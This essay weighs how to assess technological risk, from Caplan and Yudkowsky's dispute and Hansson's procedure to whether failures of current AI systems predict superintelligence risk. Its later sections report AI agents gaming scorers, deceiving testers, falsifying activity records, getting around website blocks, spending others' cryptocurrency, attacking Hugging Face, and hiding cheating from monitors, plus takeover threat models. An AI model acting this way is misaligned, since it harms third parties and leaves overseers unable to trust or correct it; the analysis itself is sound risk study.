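The economist Bryan Caplan relies on the record of a very broad class of developments. In a post for Econlib (2016), he observes that industrialisation, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration have all done enormous good so far, though people with morbid imaginations can picture each of them ending in catastrophe. To estimate the danger, he starts from the base rate of catastrophe, which he thinks must be tiny because humanity can hardly have been lucky a million times in a row. He then asks how long the good record has lasted, and finally how long people have been predicting doom. If they have been wrong for centuries, he reasons, they are probably prone to panic about that subject. One reader of the post quoted Adam Smith's remark that hardly five years went by without a book claiming to prove that England was getting poorer, when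 it was getting richer.

Another reader replied that until perhaps ten generations ago nobody had the power to destroy humanity, so nearly all of the million escapes involved no luck.

Caplan challenged people who fear some of these catastrophes but not others to explain the difference. Caplan's *So Far* reprints the answer of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says he fears AI because he has a causal model of how it would go wrong. In his model, intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very capable AI would not automatically be kind. Almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and hide its intentions, and it might become much more capable very quickly. Yudkowsky has no comparable model of how immigration would destroy the world.

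Yudkowsky also distinguishes *surface generalisations*, such as "living standards keep rising", from *deep* ones, such as the law of gravity. If telescopes showed a giant asteroid heading for the Earth, nobody would conclude that it will miss because living standards have always risen. Likewise, physicists expect carbon dioxide to push temperatures above anything a local thermometer has recorded, because they understand how the gas behaves. Technology's good record so far is entirely the product of human brains, and he compares using that record to predict how AI will turn out to predicting the billiard balls in one barrel from those in another.

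Caplan accepts much of this, including that AI would not automatically be kind and would have reasons to seek resources. But he says the same is true of people, and he finds it a flimsy reason to worry. He thinks some governments will build dangerous AI on purpose, though he finds this no more frightening than the dangerous governments that already exist. His main disagreement is about speed. He doubts that AI will improve very rapidly, and says he will be grateful if self-driving cars arrive by the time his younger son can drive, ten years after he was writing. He also wishes Yudkowsky had given a probability and a date, since almost anything is a "possibility".

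Companies were running driverless taxis in several American cities within those ten years, so Caplan seems to have been too doubtful about progress. But the taxis came from many years of gradual work rather than the sudden leap that worried Yudkowsky.

A deep generalisation should override a surface one if people have tested it well and know enough to apply it. Gravity is very well tested, but predictions based on it still depend on the data. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%, and further observations cut it to nearly zero within a week. Yudkowsky's model of AI was not nearly as well tested as gravity when he wrote, and he granted that other people's understanding of it wouldn't and shouldn't feel so crisp. An assessor can therefore reasonably start from the base rate, and should move away from it to the extent that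 the steps of a causal argument have survived testing.

Caplan likes to settle such disputes by betting. One of his readers objected that the pessimist can't win, because nobody will be alive to pay. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem in their 2017 bet by having Caplan pay $100 upfront. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by 2030.

### Hansson's procedure

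Assessors often have neither a good reference class nor a well-tested causal model, and they still have to decide which possibilities deserve attention. They can't attend to all of them, since almost any decision could somehow lead to disaster. Hansson proposed two tests for sorting the arguments, and later built them into a procedure with five steps:

1. Look for possibilities that point in different directions, and not only the ones that somebody has already raised.
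2. Ask scientists to make the vague possibilities more specific and to rule out the ones that are false.
3. Apply two symmetry tests. The *test of alternative effects* asks whether the technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. The *test of alternative causes* asks whether the same result, or an equally important one, is just as plausible without the technology.
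4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. They are more serious if they are new, if they have no limits in space or time, and if they interfere with complex systems that are in balance.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision from various possible futures, and choose a course of action that would be defensible in all of them. Hansson calls this *hypothetical retrospection*.

The test of alternative causes rules out arguments on both sides. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it, but almost any useful new technology could create such a gap. Enthusiasts promised cheap ways to remove salt from seawater, but nobody knew whether the solution would come from nanotechnology or another technology, such as biotechnology.

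All five steps can be applied to one of Hansson's examples. Suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry a drug to the organ that needs it, because the devices may prove toxic in a way that nobody discovers for many years.

The first step is to look for other possibilities. The carriers might also prevent harm, by keeping a toxic drug away from healthy organs. Since the 1990s, doctors have given some cancer patients the drug doxorubicin inside microscopic fatty bubbles, partly because this damages the heart less.

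The claim that carriers may be toxic is too vague to test, but researchers can test particular shapes and materials. In 2008 a team in Edinburgh put carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long ones caused inflammation and lesions like those from long asbestos fibres, while short, tangled ones did not. This narrows the general worry about carriers to long fibres that the body cannot break down.

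The general worry then fails both symmetry tests, because the carriers could just as plausibly reduce long-term harm, and ordinary drugs can also have delayed effects. Doxorubicin, for example, can damage the heart years after treatment. The worry about long fibres passes both tests, because such fibres have no obvious benefit that safer shapes couldn't provide, and a dissolved drug leaves no fibres behind.

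The fibres are fairly serious by Hansson's criteria because they are new and might stay in the body for decades, but they would harm only the people exposed to them. A device that could copy itself and spread would be much more serious, since its effects might have no limits in space or time.

The last step is to imagine a regulator looking back from 2060. The regulator would struggle to defend having allowed durable fibres in a headache pill if those fibres had caused cancer. If the other carriers had proved safe, the regulator would also find it hard to justify a ban to the families of patients those carriers could have saved. The regulator could defend allowing carriers that the body breaks down, starting with seriously ill patients and following them for decades, while keeping long fibres out of medicines until researchers knew more.

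This is more useful than "stop" or "go ahead", but it depends largely on judging which possibilities are equally plausible. Hansson allows an opposite possibility to defeat an argument even when nobody can tell which is more plausible. This makes sense for mere possibilities, but it means the test cancels dangers most easily where people know least. Cowen remarks that AI could help people deal with other existential risks, which is an alternative effect of this kind. That possibility is at least as important as the danger that AI could cause extinction, so the outcome of the test depends on whether people have better evidence for one than for the other.

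### When "if" turns into "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks many remote possibilities should never have been considered. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes a habit of opening with a doubtful "if" and moving to a "then" presented as needing attention now. For example, if doctors could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of killing. Some enthusiasts drop the "if" and claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder.

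The mistake amounts to rounding a small probability up to one. If a device has a 5% chance of ever working, and an 80% chance of doing harm if it does, the chance of harm is 4%. People who start by assuming that the device works will put the chance of harm at 80%. People who dismiss every distant possibility round a small probability down to zero.

Nordmann also argues that ethical attention is scarce. In 2007 philosophers were debating machines that might one day read thoughts, while doctors were already using electrodes in the brain to change patients' movements and moods. He contrasts the philosophers' debate with the response to global warming, where people first confirmed the trend was real and then asked what to do about it.

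He criticises Bostrom for moving from uncertainty to equal probability. In 2006, Bostrom wrote that assuming human-level AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so it was important to consider that it might arrive within 50 years. The first part resembles the principle of indifference. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which requires a probability much lower than 50%. AI has since advanced far enough to make this look like good advice.

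Nordmann also mocked a forecast about devices that let paralysed people spell out words through brain signals. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and the forecast extended this trend to reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. That date was too early, but in 2023 two research teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. Nordmann was right that the trend guaranteed nothing and that these devices would not simply read thoughts, since they decode attempts to speak. But he was wrong to treat the prospect as too remote to deserve attention, because early work on who should control recordings from a patient's brain would have been useful.

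*Ethics, speculation, and values* (Roache, 2008) defends speculation more generally, arguing that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientists would proceed without ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. Collingridge's dilemma supports this, since ethicists who wait until the facts are clear may act too late. An unlikely outcome may deserve some attention if it would be very bad and a small change now would prevent it.

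Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, takes a position between the two. Philosophers can imagine a perfectly safe pill that stops surgeons getting tired, and ask whether surgeons would have a duty to take it. They may learn something about professional duties from the answer, but a hospital can't use it to decide what to do about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and works differently in different people. Maslen concludes that the more someone has to speculate about a technology's features, the less their conclusions can support practical advice.

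By this standard, the warning about mirror bacteria can support practical advice, because it depends mainly on the organism's reversed molecules, which are part of its definition.

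## Whether failures of present AI systems are evidence about superintelligence

Biologists can infer a good deal about how a mirror bacterium would behave because its definition specifies its molecules. A superintelligence is defined as an AI system that outperforms humans at almost every cognitive task, which leaves open how engineers would build it and what goals it would have. Nobody has built one yet, so it has no failure record. The failure record of weaker AI systems grew a great deal in 2026, and people disagree about whether it is evidence about superintelligence.

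### The transfer premise

Constructivists who hope to make superintelligence safe by learning from weaker systems have to assume that the weaker systems will fail in ways similar to superintelligence, that they will do so early enough for engineers to respond, and that the corrections will keep working as the systems improve. These assumptions roughly held for boilers. Low water weakened the metal whether an engine ran at 30 pounds per square inch or at 80, so a better pump helped at both pressures. The assumptions did not hold for the Ariane rockets, because no Ariane 4 flight could trigger the fault that destroyed Ariane 5.

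Many predictive assessors also use the failures of present systems as evidence. They tend to treat an AI system's bad behaviour as a sign of worse to come, but its good behaviour as only weak evidence of safety. Treating the two differently is reasonable if a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

Suppose an assessor thinks a system is 50% likely to be safe, and that a safe system would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass should raise the assessor's estimate to 83%. If a dangerous system would pass 90% of the time because it would usually recognise the test, a pass should raise the estimate to only 52%. A failed test would be strong evidence in both cases, lowering the estimate to about 1% in the first and 9% in the second.

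Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety if a system can recognise the tests and hide things from the testers. More capable systems are more likely to be able to do this, so passing a test may become weaker evidence as systems get more dangerous.

### The single decisive test

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that lessons from weaker systems will not be enough. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) goes roughly as follows:

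1. Training gives an AI system preferences that its makers did not choose and cannot predict.
2. While the system is weak, its makers can correct it or switch it off.
3. Once it is powerful enough to kill everyone, an attempt to do so would succeed, and nobody would be left to correct it.
4. So its makers can safely test their methods only on systems below that level.
5. The methods then have to work on the first system above that level, without any earlier trial on a system like it.

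In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote the book's conclusion that ideas and theories "need to work after the gap, on the first try". The three, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, reject most of the argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim about unpredictable preferences with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but nobody could easily have predicted that their descendants would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that selection can shape a brain only indirectly, through the genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial neural network. They think training is more like upbringing, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This criticism is fair, but the comparison with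 upbringing is only moderately reassuring, because people with similar upbringings can behave very differently once they have power.

Barnett and colleagues also doubt there will be a sharp line between systems too weak to resist correction and systems that can kill everyone. Microsoft, for example, is in between, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them. OpenAI's language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, which they credit to repeated correction after release rather than to any single solution.

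Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the point about gradual progress. They compare such progress to raising hostile dragons, which will roast their keepers once grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody can learn how training affects them.

Gradual progress helps the constructivist, but it isn't enough. AI systems could improve gradually and still fail catastrophically without warning, just as a person can fall suddenly through lake ice that thins gradually towards the middle. The constructivist also needs smaller failures to appear while there is still time to change course. Microsoft is also an imperfect comparison for a superintelligence, because it depends on many thousands of employees who would refuse to help it attack everyone.

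### Whether anyone could refute the argument

Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Millions of people use AI systems every day and hardly ever catch one plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because companies train their systems until they seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could explain away good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence.

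The comparison with a colleague leaves out two differences. People have long experience of colleagues bringing food, with extremely few poisonings, but no such experience with very capable AI systems. An AI system may also have been trained to seem generous, while the colleague has not.

The book's online appendix does offer some evidence, including AI models that used blackmail, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users excessively. Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases show "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues argue that the cases fit a theory of human-like drives better, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. But a reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this matters less than it seems, because a single human with superhuman intelligence and selfish preferences would also be very dangerous.

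Another reader defended arguments that do not rest on observation. If there are good reasons to expect a kind of failure only in very capable systems, its absence so far does not refute those reasons. This is right, but the reasons have to be good. Yudkowsky and Soares's final prediction may be impossible to test safely, but researchers can safely test some of their premises, such as whether AI systems acquire goals that nobody intended, whether they behave differently when there are signs that someone is watching, and whether training that works in one setting works in another.

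Barnett and colleagues' own position also needs to be open to refutation. They hold that the most plausible future risks already have precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task as its makers intended. This comes close to assuming that evidence from present systems applies to more capable ones. A serious failure without precedent would count against their position, as would a failure that engineers corrected in one model but that returned in a more capable one.

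### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a fuller reason to expect useful warnings. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people should treat AI like earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes could do serious harm.

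Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a well-known story in which an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that nobody would give such a system much power. A robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system has to show it is reliable in minor tasks before an organisation trusts it with major ones.

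A system could pass these early tests by deceiving its testers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models already deceive people to some extent, but call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Engineers can examine a system's inner workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on safeguards elsewhere, such as good computer security.

The AI Futures Project replies to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group's forecasters expect AI systems to start improving themselves rapidly within two to ten years, and they think the least cautious users will set the pace of adoption. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, although hospitals had hardly adopted modern AI for official purposes. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owners withdrew it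 briefly, and millions of people kept asking it for facts after it returned.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also shows how an early test can mislead. Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the program was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly. It supports them in that people noticed the failure, but only after the program had passed its tests and hospitals had started using it.

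The two sides also disagree about how different a superintelligence would be from the systems people can test. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If similar limits apply to most abilities, the strongest systems may not be very different from earlier ones, and lessons from their failures should transfer fairly well. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be near the human level, since the best human forecasters have improved since the 1980s. It accepts that monitoring and similar controls are useful for systems of roughly human ability, but thinks relying on them against a hostile superintelligence would be like using ordinary computer security against a national intelligence agency.

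### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if people do not know whether its true size is zero and research might settle the question. The risk that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth was speculative because further observations could settle it, whereas the risk of nuclear war in the next decade is not, because it depends on how events unfold and further observation is unlikely to settle it. They classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts disastrously against the intentions of its makers or users, as speculative. The paperclip story, for example, rests on assumptions that research may show to be false.

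The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Someone with perfect knowledge of the future would put the chance of a nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, as they would for the asteroid. Some facts that nobody knows yet could also largely settle either question, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will pursue goals. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

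The distinction seems useful for deciding what to study, but not for deciding how much to worry. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a danger is imaginary and a 10% chance that it is real, in which case it has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The overall chance of disaster is 2%, so people who have to decide today should take it as seriously as a danger with a known 2% chance of killing everyone. If they can wait, research is much more valuable for the uncertain danger, because it may show that they need no precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty, alongside resilience.

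The AI Futures Project's other example is the start of the Covid pandemic. On 3 March 2020, Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated from the rapid rise in cases, and "base-raters", who thought that the world rarely changes so quickly. Cowen, who later recommended radical agnosticism about AI, leaned towards the growthers. The growthers were right, although their forecast depended on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project admits that it could instead have picked a false alarm, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The growthers had better evidence than people have about superintelligence, because they could count cases and knew about earlier pandemics.

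### A run of safe releases

AI companies have released many models without a catastrophe, including some that people had worried about. Scott Alexander compares this to a patient who takes increasing doses of an untested drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams might be dangerous, then 250, then 500, and each time the patient is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had said only that some dose would eventually kill, not which one.

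The patient should still learn something from the safe doses. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that one of the next ten AI models will be catastrophic, with each equally likely to be the one, and a 10% chance that all ten will be safe. As the releases go by safely, the researcher's estimates should change like this:

| Safe releases so far | Chance that the next one is catastrophic | Chance that all ten are safe |
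|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 16% | 18% |
| 9 | 47% | 53% |

The researcher becomes more optimistic about the whole series but more worried about the next release, because the researcher was confident that the danger lay somewhere in these ten models. Someone who thought the danger could come at any time in the next hundred models would become only slightly more worried after nine safe ones.

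The bolder a failed prediction is, the more credibility the person who made it should lose. If a doctor is right that each dose of a drug has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the patient has only a 1 in 8 chance of surviving three doses. A patient who survives all three has good reason to look for another doctor. So it matters what people who worry about AI predicted. The rule of three does not help with AI, because each new model is a different system.

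### How much evidence people want

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks experts disagree about superintelligence mainly because they need different amounts of evidence to be convinced. Some want direct proof of danger before they worry. Others, including Nielsen, already find the arguments worrying enough, although these rest partly on toy models, which are simplified and leave out most of the detail.

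He compares the dispute with early climate science. Around 1900, Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal would warm the Earth. Knut Ångström disagreed because he inferred from measurements of carbon dioxide in a tube that the gas already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. Both had toy models, and scientists began to develop satisfactory ones only in the 1950s and 1960s. By the 1990s, scientists agreed that human emissions were warming the climate.

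Ångström's example also shows that an experiment can mislead people if its result doesn't transfer. He had a laboratory result and was still wrong, because how heat escapes from the thin, cold air high in the atmosphere matters most, and a tube at ground level is a poor model of that. Nielsen also notes that superintelligence may be harder to model than the climate, since a system far more intelligent than people could act in decisive ways that they cannot predict.

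Nielsen's diagnosis explains why people can read the same evidence and still disagree, but it doesn't show which threshold is right. That depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, it is reasonable to require less evidence to leave a building that may be on fire than to convict someone of arson.

He also thinks both sides pay too much attention to whether AI systems will escape human control. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still help a small group make a devastating weapon. The system would be working as advertised, so even a complete list of cases of AI agents disobeying would give no warning of this danger.

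### The record of AI failures

Yampolskiy tried to use past failures to forecast future ones in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2019). The examples include a Soviet warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983 and a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive on Twitter in 2016. Yampolskiy concluded from them that an AI system designed to do something will eventually fail to do it, and predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious. But Yampolskiy warns that a single failure of a superintelligence might leave no chance of recovery, so people may not be able to learn from every failure.

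The most serious recorded failure so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. A mistake in the test made many of its tasks impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

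Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but their written reasoning showed that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. The scorer apparently did not check this. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own activity, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated.

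The investigation had limits. It covered mainly one week, and the investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it off. They had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say the removals did not affect anything important to their conclusions, except where noted.

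The numbers are also hard to turn into a failure rate. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and only a small fraction, 700, joined the attack. But those 700 recruited and helped one another, so their failures were not independent, and it is probably better to count the attack as one very large failure. An assessor who had tested each agent alone would have learned little about this risk, since a single agent could not have done what the group did.

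Cotra gave a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She thought the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. No takeover has happened, so nobody knows what halfway to one looks like. She also made a more definite forecast that within about six months agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. She noted that the agents in July were not trying hard to hide from people and could easily have done more, so a later group might not give such a clear warning.

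Smaller failures have accumulated too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving AI by 16 October. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, an agent used someone else's cryptocurrency to pay for something it needed for a task. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether this was acceptable, but went ahead anyway. In the most recent case, on 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports.

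OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of these cases until months after they happened. It found the cryptocurrency payment in September, nearly three months after it was made. By mid-October the company had replaced that model's family with a more capable flagship, so anyone applying the lesson had to assume that it also held for the new model. Steamboat builders, by contrast, usually learned about an explosion at once and went on building much the same boats.

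The 19 cases also do not show how often AI agents misbehave, because the list does not include the number of tasks they completed without trouble. OpenAI set up its list only after the July attack, so a rise in published cases may partly reflect more careful searching. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has a similar problem. Of its 24 incidents from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. A company that publishes more will have more incidents on the list, so these counts do not mean that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. Yampolskiy's prediction that failures would become more serious seems to have come true, but failures per task may have fallen, as steamboat explosions per mile did while deaths were rising.

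### Two readings of the change

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared the predictions of catastrophe with what AI systems had done by November 2025, eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. El Louadi looked for three things that the predictions required: sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness that did not come from people, and deadly misalignment that nobody could fix. None had appeared in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good first described an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi concluded that people should be more sceptical that a catastrophe was near.

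The sixty years were a shorter trial than they sound, because for most of that time computers were far too weak to do any of these things. Suppose someone thought the theory was 50% likely, with only a 5% chance of seeing such signs by 2025 if it was true. Seeing none should lower that person's confidence only to about 49%. El Louadi also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a well-known test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

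People who expected the worst can say that strategic behaviour appeared within a year of El Louadi's paper, so its earlier absence was a poor guide to what would follow. The agents coordinated, assigned one another work and tampered with evidence without being told to. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already described AI systems that get round their restrictions to finish a task as "the most classic alignment failure of all".

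Constructivists can say that this is how learning from failures should work. The attack was conspicuous, killed nobody, and happened in systems that people could still switch off. OpenAI then cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. El Louadi could add that the attack did not involve sustained self-improvement, was not deadly, and has not been shown to reflect an unfixable problem. But it would be strange to wait for evidence that the problem is unfixable, because people who had observed deadly misalignment that nobody could fix could do little about it.

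The attack counts against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They expect the risks of AI to come mainly from its use rather than its development, because organisations will try systems out on minor tasks first. But the agents attacked another company during a test, before anyone had trusted them with anything important. On the other hand, the main model failed an early test and OpenAI withdrew it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

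People also disagree about the cause. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* said that people had predicted such behaviour long ago, though not in detail. Another blamed the test, in which 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and pointed out that impossible tasks are a standard way to make AI agents cheat. But the agents in the hospital data and cryptocurrency cases were doing other tasks, which suggests that the test isn't the whole explanation and that a better one wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

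The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, has a broader explanation. He thinks OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program gives full marks to cheating it doesn't detect, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. Engineers can correct this if they can detect the cheating. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

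### Whether corrections transfer

A constructivist needs both failures and corrections to carry over from present systems to superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues' example of OpenAI's language models suggests that engineers can at least keep making corrections as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor are less hopeful about one kind of correction, in which companies train models to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. These refusals have proved extremely brittle, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the weakness is inherent, because whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for tricking an employee into giving away a password.

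People can also undo a correction on purpose. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic agent. A correction that anyone can remove cheaply gives little protection, even if it would otherwise have transferred to stronger models. The example does not show that corrections fail by themselves in those models.

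A correction can also remove the evidence of a failure without removing the failure. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes how this could happen. If engineers penalise a model when its written reasoning reveals that it is cheating, but still reward it for finishing tasks, the model scores best by cheating without saying so. The reader thinks that a separate phase of training that rewards only readable reasoning would avoid this conflict.

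A model might cheat on 100 of 1,000 tasks and say so in 80 of them. After such training, it might cheat on 110 and say so in only 20. Anyone who counted only the open cheating would think cheating had fallen by 75%, when it had actually risen. The rest would be hidden, like the crack between the plates of the Brockton boiler, but here the attempt to correct the problem would have helped to hide it.

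Engineers could discover this with a check that the training had not affected, but that check can also be flawed. The METR investigators used AI agents to analyse the July attack, and one agent's account was substantially misleading because it did not make clear that an attacker had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators had no specific evidence that the agent had done this on purpose. A reliable check may be even harder to find for a system that is better at getting around checks than its testers are.

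None of this settles whether a correction that works on a weaker model will also work on a much stronger one. Researchers could study that by giving the same training to a series of increasingly capable models and using separate checks to see whether a corrected failure comes back. Barnett and colleagues' case would be stronger if the correction held through several generations, and Yudkowsky and Soares's would be stronger if the failure came back in a form that the usual tests missed. Even the last model would be weaker than a superintelligence, so people would still have to extrapolate.

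## Ways of deciding that use both kinds of evidence

People deciding about a technology can't wait for every dispute about the evidence to end, but they may be able to wait for some of the evidence. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out what this kind of waiting is worth in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry did so independently. Suppose a government has to decide whether a company may flood a wild valley to make a reservoir. It can refuse this year and still agree next year, but it can't get the valley back once it has agreed. Refusing for now therefore has an extra benefit if the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth. Economists call this benefit *option value* (Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value"). A government that considers only average outcomes and decides once and for all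 will overlook this benefit and take irreversible steps too often.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a new technology will bring a gain of 10 if it is benign and an irreversible loss of 200 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 4%. People can go ahead now or wait a few years, which reduces any later gain or loss by a tenth. What waiting is worth depends on how much they learn in the meantime:

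| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 | 1.6 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.96 × 9 | 8.64 |
| Wait for an unreliable study | 0.9 × (0.9 × 9.6 − 0.5 × 8) | 4.18 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.9 × 1.6 | 1.44 |

If people learn whether the technology is harmful, they use it only if it is benign, so they never suffer the loss. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble later for slightly lower stakes. The unreliable study detects only half of harmful technologies and wrongly flags a tenth of benign ones, but it is still well worth waiting for. A study with no false alarms would need to detect only one in 45 harmful technologies to justify the delay.

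Waiting can also make sense to people who disagree about the danger. If a study will reveal whether the technology is harmful, waiting is better than going ahead whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.5%, so assessors who put the chance at 1% and at 30% should both want to wait. But if nobody can learn anything without using the technology, waiting is never the best choice, and a small difference in the estimate can change the decision. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 4% should go ahead, while someone who puts it at 5% should refuse.

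Much of the dispute between the constructivist and predictive views is therefore about whether people can learn about a technology without deploying it. A constructivist who thinks that real faults appear only in use will see little value in a delay, while a predictive assessor who trusts theory and laboratory work will see a lot. The answer differs between technologies. Biologists can test whether mirror proteins escape the immune system without making a mirror bacterium, but nobody can discover in a laboratory what a new communications technology will do to politics.

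Waiting can sacrifice more than the example suggests. A delay that lost more than five sixths of the gain would not be worthwhile even if it revealed the truth. Patients who need a new drug may lose everything by waiting. The example also assumes that everyone waits. If a rival goes ahead, the world faces the 4% risk whatever the cautious developer does.

### Learning in small steps

Researchers can discover some of a technology's dangers in a laboratory, but often others appear only in use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing such a technology is a social experiment, and should meet conditions like those doctors must meet before experimenting on patients. Among his sixteen conditions are that the experimenters have no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and that they contain the hazards,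 increase the scale gradually, monitor the results, and be able and willing to stop. Other conditions protect the people involved, who should know about the experiment and be able to withdraw from it.

A small trial is very useful if the harm it can cause is also small. Suppose people use the technology from the example at a hundredth of its full scale during the waiting period, gaining 0.1 if it is benign and losing 2 if it is harmful. If the trial reveals which it is, the plan is worth about 8.66, slightly more than waiting for a perfect study. But if the harm spreads by itself, as it might with a mirror bacterium, even a tiny trial can cause the full loss of 200. The plan is then worth only 0.74, which is worse than going ahead at once, because people take the full risk and get most of the benefit late.

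Small trials can also miss harms that depend on scale or take a long time to appear. Nobody could have discovered traffic jams by testing ten cars, or asbestosis in a four-year trial. Van de Poel's conditions are hard to meet when a technology could harm people who never use it, because they cannot withdraw.

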